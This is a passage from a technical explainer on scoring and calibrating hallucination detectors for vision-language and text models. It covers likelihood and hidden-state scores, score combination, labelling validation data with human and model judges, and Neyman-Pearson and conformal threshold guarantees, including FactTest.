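Mirroring makes the true claim false, so its likelihood should fall and its score should be positive. The false claim becomes true, so its score should be negative. The average scores were +0.034 for true claims and −0.066 for false ones, and the AUROC rose to 0.765.

The same method does not work for "above" and "below". Turning the photograph upside down gave an AUROC of 0.50, because upside-down scenes are so unlike ordinary photographs that the model's likelihoods become uninformative. A useful alteration therefore has to reverse the truth of the claim and still leave a normal-looking picture. For counts, colours and relative sizes, the blank-image score was close to chance (0.50 to 0.58), and none of the alterations the team tried helped. In the description of the sleeping dog, this kind of score might catch the invented remote but probably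 not the sofa's wrong colour.

Likelihood scores also require more access than the Yes probability does, because the interface must return probabilities for a claim the customer supplies, not only for text the model generates. A service that receives only text from the model can still compare answers with and without the photograph. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for reading heart scans that compared its component models' answers with those they gave without images and to reworded questions. They report that the system eliminated mirages without losing diagnostic accuracy.

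### Hidden states

The hidden-state score in the table compares the middle layers of the model with the last ones, on the theory that the internal representation of a hallucinated claim drifts late in processing. For each token t in the claim, Atabuzzaman and colleagues average the hidden states over the last four layers and over the eight before them, and compute

s(c) = average over t of cos(hₜ,middle, hₜ,late).

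This gave AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.58. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead tests whether hidden states can be used to detect when an answer resembles the one the model gives without the image.

Classifiers trained on hidden states and labelled examples do better than scores from token probabilities or text, but not reliably. In OpenHalDet's question-answering tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.82, the best token-probability score 0.76 and the best text-only score 0.74. With Llama 3.2 3B, however, all three groups averaged 0.66 over all tasks, to within 0.01. A customer who has only text or token probabilities misses some of the best results, but a well-chosen score can still beat a poor one that uses hidden states.

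### What a weak score costs

Split calibration's guarantee still holds with a weak score, but the service loses more correct claims. Suppose again that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width and the service must miss at most 5% of hallucinations. On LLaVA-1.5's COCO claims, CLIP's AUROC of 0.631 would let it keep about 12% of the correct claims, while the Yes probability's 0.819 would let it keep 36%. For Qwen2.5-VL, CLIP would let it keep 5%, no more than random scores would, and the Yes probability would let it keep 23%.

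Xu and colleagues derive the same kind of cost for the accepted-error rate. With π for the share of claims that are hallucinated, m for the missed-hallucination rate and k for the share of correct claims accepted, the accepted-error rate stays at or below α only if

m / k ≤ (1 − π)α / (π(1 − α)).

With π = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.21, so the detector must accept correct claims at nearly five times the rate at which it accepts hallucinated ones. On the ROC plot, this condition is a straight line from the origin, and allowed thresholds lie on or above it. A strong score's curve crosses the line farther from the origin than a weak score's, so the detector can accept more claims. A guessing detector's curve never reaches the allowed region, so the service could not accept any claims.

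Performance under a strict error limit therefore depends on the part of the ROC curve near the origin, where the highest-scoring errors are, and AUROC may not reflect it. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues replaced CLIP scores with the Yes probability, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that were empty fell from 57% to 25% on COCO but rose from 61% to 78% on birds, dogs and cars, although AUROC increased in both cases.

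*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in text models. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B could not get its error rate on answered questions below 15% with any entropy score unless it declined nearly every question, because some of its wrong answers had entropy as low as its right ones. Combining entropy with a classifier trained on hidden states lowered this limit.

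### Combining scores

Two scores that fail on different claims can cover for each other. Pawar and colleagues combined agreement among repeated answers with token probabilities, which sometimes reveal doubt even when every answer is the same. Their simplest method, TopK, measures uncertainty as

U = average of Hᵢ + variance of ℓᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the average entropy over the candidate tokens in answer i, and ℓᵢ is that answer's average log-probability. The detector score is −U. A method called CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty of the main answer by its average difference in meaning from the other answers. Two further methods need labelled examples for training. "Gated" uses semantic entropy when the answers form several groups and a classifier on token probabilities when they form one, while "Stacked" gives both kinds of signal to a single classifier.

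TopK had the highest AUROC, 0.812, on the cheques read by GPT-5.4, even though the interface returned only one candidate per token and TopK could therefore use only its variance term. Gated reached 0.809, Stacked at most 0.808, and CoCoA 0.770. With 154 cheques, the differences among TopK, Gated and Stacked are too small to matter.

Comparing detectors at fixed false-alarm rates is closer to how a bank would use one. Across the three models that read cheques, Gated caught the most hallucinations at false-alarm rates of 1% to 3%, but another method caught more at higher rates. Raising the allowed rate from 5% to 15%, which triples the false alarms, caught many more errors on the cheques but hardly any more on summaries of financial texts, where the models consistently repeated their mistakes with high confidence.

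Stacked had the best or joint-best AUROC in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the best in 20. That makes it a reasonable default for a service with enough labels to train the classifier on one set and choose the threshold on another.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine scores without training a classifier. Their method compares a new claim with n correct calibration claims on each of K scores. With higher scores meaning better support, it computes for score j

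qⱼ = (1 + number of correct calibration claims scoring no higher than the new claim) / (n + 1).

A small qⱼ means that very few correct claims score so low. The method sorts the K values from smallest to largest and flags the claim if, for any j, the j-th smallest is at most

(j / K) × α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)),

where α is the target false-alarm rate and ε is a small safety margin. The sum in the denominator allows for scores that are correlated with one another. With enough calibration data, the false-alarm rate stays at or below α with confidence 1 − δ.

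If the photo-description service combines CLIP with the Yes probability, sets α = 0.1 and ignores ε, the two cut-offs are 0.033 and 0.067. With its 800 correct claims, it would flag a new claim if at most 25 of them scored as low as the new claim on at least one score, or if at most 52 did on each score.

The tests covered four agreement scores, four text models and two question-answering datasets. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the score based on similarity of wording across answers caught the most hallucinations in two of the eight model-dataset pairs and the fewest in five. Combining the scores mainly protects against choosing the wrong one. The combination was best in three pairs and never more than 4.4 percentage points behind the best single score.

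The formal guarantee does not cover these catch rates, because the researchers tuned the cut-offs to produce 10% false alarms and 1,000 calibration examples were too few for the theorem. Their labels also favoured agreement scores, because a question counted as correct only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers matched the reference, so one with widely scattered answers automatically counted as hallucinated. A service that labels individual claims against photographs should expect lower catch rates.

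## Collecting and labelling the validation data

Once the photo-description service has chosen a score, it needs labelled claims to set τ. A conformal guarantee covers new claims that resemble the calibration claims, and the labels determine what counts as an error. If the sample is unrepresentative or the labels are wrong, the service still gets a threshold, but the true error rate may be far from the target.

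### From photographs to labelled claims

The service can build its data in five steps.

1. Draw photographs at random from those that users actually send, keeping the blurred and badly lit ones.
2. Run the exact model, prompt and settings that users will get, and save the responses.
3. Split each response into claims with the same splitting prompt that the live system will use.
4. Label each claim against its photograph, without looking at the detector's score.
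5. Divide the photographs into three sets, for tuning, calibration and final testing, with all the claims from one photograph in the same set.

The second step matters because one model's responses are a poor substitute for another's. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) compared five models' captions of random COCO images. Of the objects described as present in LLaVA-1.5's captions, 28.2% were absent from the image, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for the four newer models. Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that a new version of the model requires a new calibration, even if the model is accessed through a commercial interface.

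Splitting needs care because a caption can name an object without claiming that it is there. Hsu and colleagues give the example of "a bench for people to sit on", which does not claim that people are present. Other examples are denials ("no cars are visible"), a painting of a ship, and hedges such as "possibly a remote control". If the splitter turns that hedge into "there is a remote control", labellers will judge a stronger statement than the model made. Whether a hedge counts as a claim is a matter of convention, so the service should settle it in its splitting and labelling instructions.

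The tuning set is for every choice before calibration, such as which score to use, how to word the Yes/No question and how to weight a combination of scores. The calibration set is used only to set τ, and the final test set only to measure the result. If the service compared five scores on its calibration set and kept the best, part of that score's advantage would be luck, and τ could be too low for new photographs. The same concern applies to the model's own training data. When Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on chest X-rays, they retrained one of the report-writing models so that it had never seen any patient in the evaluation.

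### Several claims from one photograph

A description may contain 20 claims, and it is tempting to label them all and treat them as 20 examples. But claims about one photograph tend to be wrong together, for example when the model has mistaken a kitchen for a laboratory. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what this costs. If each photograph supplies c claims and the errors of two claims from the same photograph have correlation ρ, then n claims carry about as much information as

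n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 claims from 100 photographs and ρ = 0.3, this is 1,000 / 3.7, or about 270. The rank argument also fails, because these claims are not exchangeable with one from a new photograph.

One remedy is to label a single claim per photograph, as the service did with its 1,000 photographs. It should pick the claim at random, because hallucinations tend to come late in long captions and labelling the first claim of each description would miss many of them. Hsu and colleagues could separate real from hallucinated objects by position alone with an AUROC of 0.81 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.67 to 0.72 on the newer models.

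Picking one claim per photograph also changes what the guarantee covers. Suppose half the photographs produce 4 claims each, with 10% hallucinated, and half produce 16 claims each, with 30% hallucinated. A random claim from a random photograph is hallucinated 20% of the time, but 26% of all the claims users receive are hallucinated. The guarantee applies to a random claim from a random photograph, so long descriptions count for less in it than they do among all the claims users receive.

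The other remedy is to treat the whole response as the unit. Li and colleagues reduce each response to one number, the lowest threshold at which its remaining error is within the tolerance. The claims inside a response can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the responses are exchangeable, but every claim needs a label. In one of their samples, 50 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 contained 1,182 claims, or about 24 each. At that rate, 400 calibration responses need about 9,500 labels, compared with 400 labels for 400 photographs with one claim each.

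Photographs can also depend on one another, for instance when a few users send most of them. Li and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using only one X-ray per patient.

### Where the labels come from

People who compare the claim with the photograph are the usual reference. They are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. When two annotators relabelled 250 object mentions for Hsu and colleagues, they gave the same label 91.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.79. It is defined as

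κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims.

Projects handle disagreements between annotators in different ways. For *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in vision-language models, three annotators discussed each disputed item until they agreed on a verdict. The SHROOM-Visions dataset of hallucinated passages instead keeps the level of agreement, which *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) groups into values of about 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Dropping disputed claims is reasonable for a benchmark but risky for calibration, because users will still receive such claims and the guarantee would cover only the clear ones. Counting every disputed claim as hallucinated is safer for limits on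 the accepted-error rate or the response error rate, since it can only raise the apparent error. For the missed-hallucination rate, it usually raises τ as well, but it can lower τ if the disputed claims score below the other hallucinations.

Expert reports can replace the annotator's own reading of the image. For chest X-rays, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the physician's report and told it to accept a claim only if the report directly supported it. Comparing two texts is easier than reading an X-ray, but a true finding that the physician left out counts as an error, so these labels are too strict. Li and colleagues were more lenient with everyday scenes, telling GPT-4o to ignore small differences, such as a slotted spoon described as a regular one, and to flag a wrong colour only if it was critical to the claim. A threshold based on those labels limits only serious errors, which might not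 include the blue sofa in the dog description.

Existing annotations are free, and many studies use those in the COCO collection, where people marked objects from 80 categories. The COCO annotations don't cover colours, actions or positions, and they contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the labels of 500 COCO images used in a popular hallucination benchmark. Of the "present" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "absent" labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that the original annotations miss 13.1% of individual objects. Many of these probably belong to a category already marked in the image, such as one more person in a crowd, so missing them would not change whether the category is labelled as present.

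If an object is wrongly labelled "absent", a correct claim that it is present looks like a hallucination. Wrong "present" labels hide hallucinations, which was a large problem in the easiest version of the benchmark, where the absent objects are chosen at random. The model Ovis2-8B had 22 false detections under the original labels and 45 under the corrected ones, so the original labels had hidden about half of them.

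CHAIR, the standard metric for matching a caption's words against COCO, also treats every named object as a claim that the object is in the image, even when the caption only mentions it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that such mentions make up 28% to 37% of the hallucinations CHAIR counts for the four newer models, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5.

### How well model judges agree with people

Most recent calibration studies use a multimodal model as a judge because it can label thousands of claims of any type. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two people on the 1,182 claims mentioned above. The average intraclass correlation was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.87). This statistic is the share of the variation in the labels that comes from differences between the claims rather than between the labellers, and 1 means perfect agreement. Atabuzzaman and colleagues had one person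 review 372 claims that GPT-5.4 had labelled. The person and the model agreed on 86.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.71.

Results from other checks vary more. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), experts judged 87% of about 300 claim labels from Gemini to be correct. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on only 66.5% of answers about images, where chance would give about 50%. A judge that labels one model's outputs accurately may be less accurate on a better model's. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that different judges agreed less once training had made captions more accurate, because the remaining errors were subtler. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on outputs from LLaVA-1.5, which had the highest error rate of the four models they tested on scenes, so their result probably overstates how accurately GPT-4o would label newer models' outputs.

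These agreement figures don't show which way a judge errs. The judge in *MemLens* agreed with the human verdict on 94% of 484 items, but in 29 of the 31 disagreements it accepted an answer that people had rejected. Leniency varies between judges. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that one annotator had identified and GPT-5.2 missed one, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient.

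*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one cause of disagreement. Some judges interpret the image correctly when asked about it directly, but still accept a plausible response that contradicts the image. A service should therefore count the two kinds of disagreement separately.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the effect of random labelling mistakes. They flipped a share of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5's COCO descriptions, set the threshold again, and measured the error on test responses with the original labels. This error is the average share of accepted claims that are wrong, counting an empty response as zero.

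| Labels flipped | Threshold | True error | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | under 0.1% | 77% |

Random flips made the filter stricter because most high-scoring claims are correct. If a share e of the accepted claims is wrong and a share η of the labels is flipped, the share that appears wrong is

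e + η(1 − 2e).

With e = 2% and η = 15%, the apparent error rate is 16.4%. Even if every accepted claim were correct, 15% would be labelled as errors, so the filter could meet its 10% target only by returning nothing for most photographs.

In tests on text models, random labelling errors also led systems to withhold good responses, but did not push the error rate above the limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels cut the share of questions answered from 85% to 8.5%. With 20% flipped, many of the systems in *SCOPE* (2026) answered almost nothing.

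One-sided labelling errors can break the calibration. Suppose the photo-description service uses a lenient judge to label its 1,000 claims, and the judge labels 40 of the 200 hallucinated claims as correct. These 40 are the most plausible hallucinations and have the highest detector scores. The service wants to miss at most 5% of hallucinations, so it sets the threshold τ to let through 8 of the 160 that the judge found, ignoring the small correction for sample size.

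| | Judge's labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 160 | 200 |
| Hallucinated claims accepted | 8 | 48 |
| Missed-hallucination rate | 5% | 24% |

If the same judge also labels the test set, the final test will again show a rate of about 5% and will not reveal the problem. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states the general point that a conformal guarantee based on noisy labels holds for the noisy labels.

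The effect on the missed-hallucination rate depends on which hallucinations the judge labels as correct. If the 40 had been a random selection, about 5% of them would have scored above τ, like the rest, and the true rate would have stayed near 5%. But a judge and a detector that are both vision-language models are likely to accept the same false claims, especially if they are the same model. Judge errors distort the accepted-error rate more easily, because any accepted hallucination that the judge labels as correct lowers the apparent rate.

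### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small set of human labels can show how often a judge errs in each direction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use such a set to correct the error rate that a judge reports on a much larger one. Let a be the share of hallucinated claims that the judge flags, b the share of correct claims that it flags, and R the true share of claims that are hallucinated. The judge then flags a share

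R_J = b + (a − b)R.

A judge with a = 0.5 and b = 0.01 would flag 4.9% of claims when 8% are hallucinated, which would seem to satisfy a 5% limit.

The correction converts the limit α to the judge's scale, α′ = b + (a − b)α, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. The service can certify that the true rate is below α if the judge flags less than

α′ − z × √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α²a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − α)²b(1 − b)/n₀ ).

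N is the number of claims with only a judge's label, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct claims in the human-labelled set. For a 5% risk of certifying a system that exceeds the limit, z is 1.645. The last two terms under the root account for error in the estimates of a and b.

Suppose the service has fixed τ and wants to confirm that at most 5% of accepted claims are hallucinated. People label 500 accepted claims and find that 20 of them, or 4%, are hallucinated. This result alone can't certify the limit, because the same kind of test on 500 human labels requires a rate below 3.4%. The service then runs the judge on these claims, and it flags 18 of the 20 hallucinated claims and 5 of the 480 correct ones. If the judge alone labels another 10,000 accepted claims, the service can certify the limit when the judge flags less than 4.5% of them. For example, if it flags 4.0%,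 the estimated true rate is 3.3% and the test is passed.

Using a weak judge can be worse than using no judge. If the judge had flagged only 10 of the 20 hallucinated claims, the estimated true rate would have had to be below 2.5%, a stricter requirement than with human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when the judge helps. When hallucinations are rare, b must be very small, or the judge's false alarms will outnumber the real errors.

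The method assumes that both sets are independent draws from the same source, that the judge flags hallucinated claims more often than correct ones, and that the human labels are true. It also relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when there are only a handful of labelled hallucinations. The service must use other data to choose its judge. Feng and colleagues tested the method only on text, including toxic comments and chatbot answers judged for safety.

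For a detector, the human-labelled claims must be ones that score above the threshold. The lenient judge in the earlier example flagged 160 of the 200 hallucinations (80%), but only 8 of the 48 that the detector accepted (17%). Using a = 0.8 to correct the accepted-error rate would leave most of the bias.

The method checks the error rate at a fixed threshold but does not choose the threshold. It is therefore safest to have people label the calibration set, and to use the judge for tuning and for a large final test with this correction. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* corrects the calibration step itself, but only for uniform noise at a known or estimated level, and a lenient judge's errors are not uniform.

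*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses a small human-labelled set differently, to keep only the machine labels whose error rate it can bound. This could help build training data for a detector, but in a calibration set it would tend to remove the difficult claims that determine where τ should be.

### Invented hallucinations

Real hallucinations can be scarce, particularly with a good model. An easy way to make more is to change a correct claim, for example by replacing "dog" with "zebra". These examples need no manual labelling and their labels are nearly always right, but the errors may be much easier to detect than a model's own.

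*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows how much the type of error can matter for text systems that answer from retrieved documents. Sinha combined three measures of how closely an answer matched the documents into one detector and calibrated it to catch 95% of hallucinations. On errors made by pairing a question with an answer from a different document, it caught 95.8% and flagged none of the correct answers. When calibrated and tested on false answers written by ChatGPT, it caught 94.5% but also flagged every correct answer.

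The detector's scores had some value on the ChatGPT answers. One of the three measures, the probability that the documents support the answer, had an AUROC of 0.81. But some false answers scored close to 1, so catching 95% of the false answers required flagging every answer that scored below about 0.999, including nearly all the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge on 200 of the same examples, flagged only 7% of the correct answers.

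Sinha calibrated a separate threshold for each dataset. A service that set its threshold on invented errors and then applied it to a real model would probably do worse than these results suggest. Invented errors with low scores would give a low τ, and the real model's plausible errors would score above it and be accepted. A final test on more invented errors would miss this problem and give excellent results.

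Tests on images support this. The benchmark that Neuhaus and Hein rechecked has three versions, each asking about different absent objects. One uses random objects, another uses those most common in the whole collection, and the hardest uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Under the original labels, Ovis2-8B wrongly reported 22 of 1,500 absent objects in the random version, 74 of 1,500 in the common version and 132 of 1,500 in the hardest. A model's own hallucinations are more often things that would fit the scene, such as the remote control next to the sofa. Invented errors can still help train a detector or check that the software works, but the hallucinated claims in the calibration set should come from the model the service will use.

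## Setting a threshold that limits missed hallucinations or false alarms

The missed-hallucination rate depends only on the scores of hallucinated claims, so the photo-description service can ignore its 800 correct calibration claims when limiting this rate. It sorts the scores of the 200 hallucinated ones from lowest to highest and uses one of them as the threshold τ.

For a 5% limit, setting the threshold at the 190th score keeps the observed error at 5%, because exactly 10 of the 200 hallucinations score above it, but the true error rate may still exceed 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this kind of choice by simulating 1,000 data sets from two overlapping bell curves. In each, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed error at or below 5%. The true error rate was below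 5% in only about half of the data sets. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better. Both methods choose the lowest threshold the data allow, so when a sample happens to understate the error, the threshold is too low.

### The average guarantee

Let n₀ be the number of hallucinated calibration claims and Tₖ the k-th lowest of their scores. If τ = Tₖ, a new hallucinated claim gets through only if it lands in one of the n₀ + 1 − k positions above Tₖ. By the rank argument, all n₀ + 1 positions are equally likely, so

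average missed-hallucination rate = (n₀ + 1 − k) / (n₀ + 1).

This is at most α if k is at least (n₀ + 1)(1 − α). The lowest position that qualifies is

k = ⌈(n₀ + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n₀ = 200 and α = 0.05, the product is 190.95, so the service takes the 191st score and lets 9 calibration hallucinations through. The average rate is 10/201, or 4.98%. The 190th score would have given 11/201, or 5.5%.

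The "+ 1" counts the new claim, and it matters a lot in small samples. Simić omits it, accepting a case if at most a share α of the calibration examples score as high, and suggests 21 examples for a 5% limit. A new case then passes if it ranks first or second out of 22, so the rank argument gives an average error rate of 2/22, or 9.1%. The omission makes a negligible difference in Simić's own experiment, which had more than 32,000 calibration examples of each class.

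### The high-confidence guarantee

A guarantee that holds on average across calibration sets can still fail for the one a service has. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) filtered claims from GPT-4's text answers and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The share of fully correct outputs was very close to the target on average, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from measuring the result on a limited number of test examples.

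To get a guarantee for a single calibration set, let q be the score that hallucinated claims exceed with probability exactly α. The true missed-hallucination rate at τ = Tₖ is above α only if Tₖ is below q, which means that at least k of the n₀ calibration scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others. The number of scores below q therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n₀ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α. This gives

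P(true rate > α) = P(at least k successes in n₀ trials) = Σ C(n₀, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n₀ − j),

where the sum runs from j = k to n₀ and C(n₀, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n₀. The service uses the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ, because a higher threshold would flag more correct claims for no reason.

The table shows the results for 200 hallucinated claims and a 5% limit.

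| Threshold | Calibration hallucinations accepted | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190th score | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| 191st score | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| 195th score | 5 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 196th score | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

With δ = 0.05, the 195th score narrowly fails to meet the requirement, so the service uses the 196th as its threshold, which misses 4 calibration hallucinations. To be confident that the miss rate stays below 5%, the service has to use a threshold with an average miss rate of 2.5%. If the detector's scores in the running example follow two bell curves of equal width, it flags about 40% of correct claims at the 191st score and 53% at the 196th. The extra confidence therefore means flagging about 100 more of the 800 correct claims.

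This rule comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits the more serious of two errors and then makes the other as rare as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed hypothesis testing along the same lines. Tong and colleagues call their procedure an "umbrella algorithm" because it works with any method that produces a score. They hold back some examples of the class whose misclassification is the more serious error, train the scoring method on the remaining data and apply the binomial rule to the scores of the held-back examples. Nie and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to a form of conformal prediction that Vladimir Vovk published in 2012.

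The binomial step assumes that the calibration claims are independent, whereas the average guarantee assumes only that they are exchangeable. If a few users supplied most of the photographs, the true rate would exceed 5% more often than the table indicates.

### Limiting false alarms instead

To limit the share of correct claims it flags, the service applies the same procedure to correct claims only, starting from the other end of the scale. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* describes both goals in medicine, where a doctor may want to select high-risk patients for treatment or to spare low-risk patients unnecessary procedures. Swapping the two labels turns one problem into the other.

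Let n₁ be the number of correct calibration claims. The service finds the r-th lowest of their scores, flags new claims that score below it and accepts the rest. In terms of τ, the threshold lies just under the r-th score. A new correct claim falls below the r-th score with average probability r/(n₁ + 1), so the average guarantee uses

r = ⌊(n₁ + 1)α⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 800 correct claims and α = 0.05, r is 40, and the detector flags 39 of the calibration claims. The high-confidence guarantee uses the largest r for which the probability of at most r − 1 successes in n₁ trials, each with success probability α, is no more than δ. With δ = 0.05, r is 30, and the detector flags 29.

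The average false-alarm rate at the 30th score is 30/801, or 3.7%. This is closer to the 5% limit than the 2.5% for missed hallucinations, because the service has four times as many correct claims as hallucinated ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, the detector would miss about 40% of hallucinations at the 40th score and 45% at the 30th.

A service that sends claims scoring between two thresholds to a reviewer can set the upper threshold using hallucinated claims and the lower one using correct claims. The chance that at least one of the two guarantees fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, so the service can use δ = 0.025 for each to have 95% confidence that both limits hold.

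### Tied scores

Both proofs so far assume that no two scores are equal, but many detectors produce ties. For example, a score based on agreement with ten new responses can take only 11 values. The guarantee on missed hallucinations still holds if the detector accepts only claims that score strictly above τ. In the binomial proof, q becomes the lowest score that hallucinated claims exceed with probability at most α. The chance that a calibration score is below q is then 1 − α or less, so the formula gives an upper limit on the risk instead of its exact value.

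The guarantee is useless, though, if the detector can meet it only by flagging every claim. Suppose the model repeats 12 of the 200 hallucinated claims every time, so their agreement score is 1. The 191st and 196th scores are then both 1, and no claim can score higher, so the detector flags everything. If the service accepted claims with a score of exactly 1, it would accept all 12, or 6% of the hallucinated calibration claims, and lose the guarantee.

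Ties can be broken by adding a small random number to every score, in the calibration set and in use, that is too small to reorder scores that differ. With the threshold at the 196th score, 4 of the 12 tied hallucinations then pass, and a new correct claim with full agreement has about a 38% chance of acceptance. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* presents the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in which the best possible rule may also decide at random when a case lies exactly on the threshold. With random tie-breaking, however, the same claim about the same photograph may pass one day and fail the next. Breaking ties with a second score, such as the Yes probability, avoids this and may also improve the ranking.

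### Too few examples

In a small calibration set, even the highest score may be too low a threshold. At a 5% limit, the average guarantee needs at least 19 hallucinated claims, and the high-confidence guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs at least 59. With fewer, the formulas give a position beyond the last score. Nie and colleagues define the score at that position as infinity, so the detector flags every claim until the service adds more hallucinated claims to the set or raises α or δ.

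Assuming a shape for the data removes the minimum sample size. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung-cancer data set with only 31 patients who have the rarer of two cancers. They assume that the measurements in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, and calculate the threshold from the fitted curves. The guarantee then depends on that assumption. If a detector's scores for the worst hallucinations bunch together near 1, the assumption fails in the range where the threshold has to lie.

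### FactTest

FactTest, by Nie and colleagues, applies the high-confidence rule to language models. For each question, the null hypothesis is that the model's answer is wrong. FactTest gives the user the answer only if it can reject this hypothesis, and otherwise returns a message that it is unsure. A type I error is therefore a wrong answer that reaches the user, so the type I error rate is the missed-hallucination rate.

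To set the threshold τ, the researchers ran a model on questions with known answers and used only the scores of its wrong answers. An answer to an open question counted as right if its first few tokens contained the reference answer, while a multiple-choice answer had to match exactly. The scores measured agreement among 5, 10 or 15 sampled answers in three ways: the entropy of the answers themselves, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, and kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity in meaning instead of separate groups.

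They also proved that if the score ranks answers almost as well as the true probability of being correct would, and there are enough wrong answers to calibrate on, the false-alarm rate is close to the lowest any detector could achieve under the same limit on missed hallucinations.

The main tests used LLaMA and OpenLLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on four text datasets. With α = 0.05, the measured type I error was at or below 5% in 68 of the 78 combinations of dataset, model and score. The highest value was 6.9%, for OpenLLaMA-7B on WiCE, a multiple-choice test about whether evidence supports claims from Wikipedia. The published rates imply that this test contained about 260 wrong answers and that the detector accepted 18 of them as correct, compared with 13 at a rate of exactly 5%. A difference of this size is not surprising with so few wrong answers, and the theorem allows the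 error rate to exceed α for a share δ of calibration sets. The results broadly match the theorem's predictions but are not a precise test of them.

The abstract reports an accuracy improvement of over 40%, which applies only to the questions that FactTest answers. The published figures also reveal how many questions those are. Let A be the model's accuracy on all questions, B its accuracy on answered questions and m the type I error. Accepted wrong answers make up a share (1 − A)m of all questions and a share 1 − B of the answered ones, so

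share answered = (1 − A)m / (1 − B).

The last column of the table comes from this formula. The rows are among the better results for each dataset.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions | Type I error | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-13B | 42% | 84% | 3.3% | 12% |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-13B | 31% | 61% | 2.9% | 5% |
| FEVER, OpenLLaMA-3B | 40% | 84% | 5.0% | 19% |
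| WiCE, LLaMA-13B | 57% | 90% | 0.2% | 1% |

The gains on ParaRel and FEVER are substantial, but the system left more than 80% of the questions unanswered. The result on WiCE is based on about ten answers. In another version, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned the models on half of the training data and calibrated on the other half. They report that this improved accuracy by 34% on HotpotQA and 28% on FEVER over R-Tuning, which trains a model to refuse questions it cannot answer. R-Tuning used all of the training data.

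In some tests, FactTest kept the type I error below the limit, but the answers it accepted were less accurate than the full set. With semantic entropy over five samples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on FEVER fell from 36% to 29%. FactTest accepted 3.9% of the wrong answers (the type I error) but, calculated from these figures, only about 2.8% of the right ones. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to get the highest scores, and a limit on missed hallucinations does not prevent this.

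FactTest also works for models that return only text. Nie and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-13B to calculate scores for questions that GPT-4o mini answered, and set the threshold using GPT-4o mini's mistakes. On ParaRel, accuracy rose from 53% to 86% with a type I error of 4%, but roughly 87% of the questions went unanswered.

### From text answers to claims about images

The theorem behind FactTest also applies to images, because it requires only a score for each output and independent draws of wrong outputs. The photo-description service can use claims in place of answers and the Yes probability in place of entropy. However, it has to check claims against photographs to label them, which is harder than looking for a reference answer in text. The hallucinations it uses for calibration must also come from the same source as those its users will see, although FactTest has an extension for some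 kinds of mismatch.

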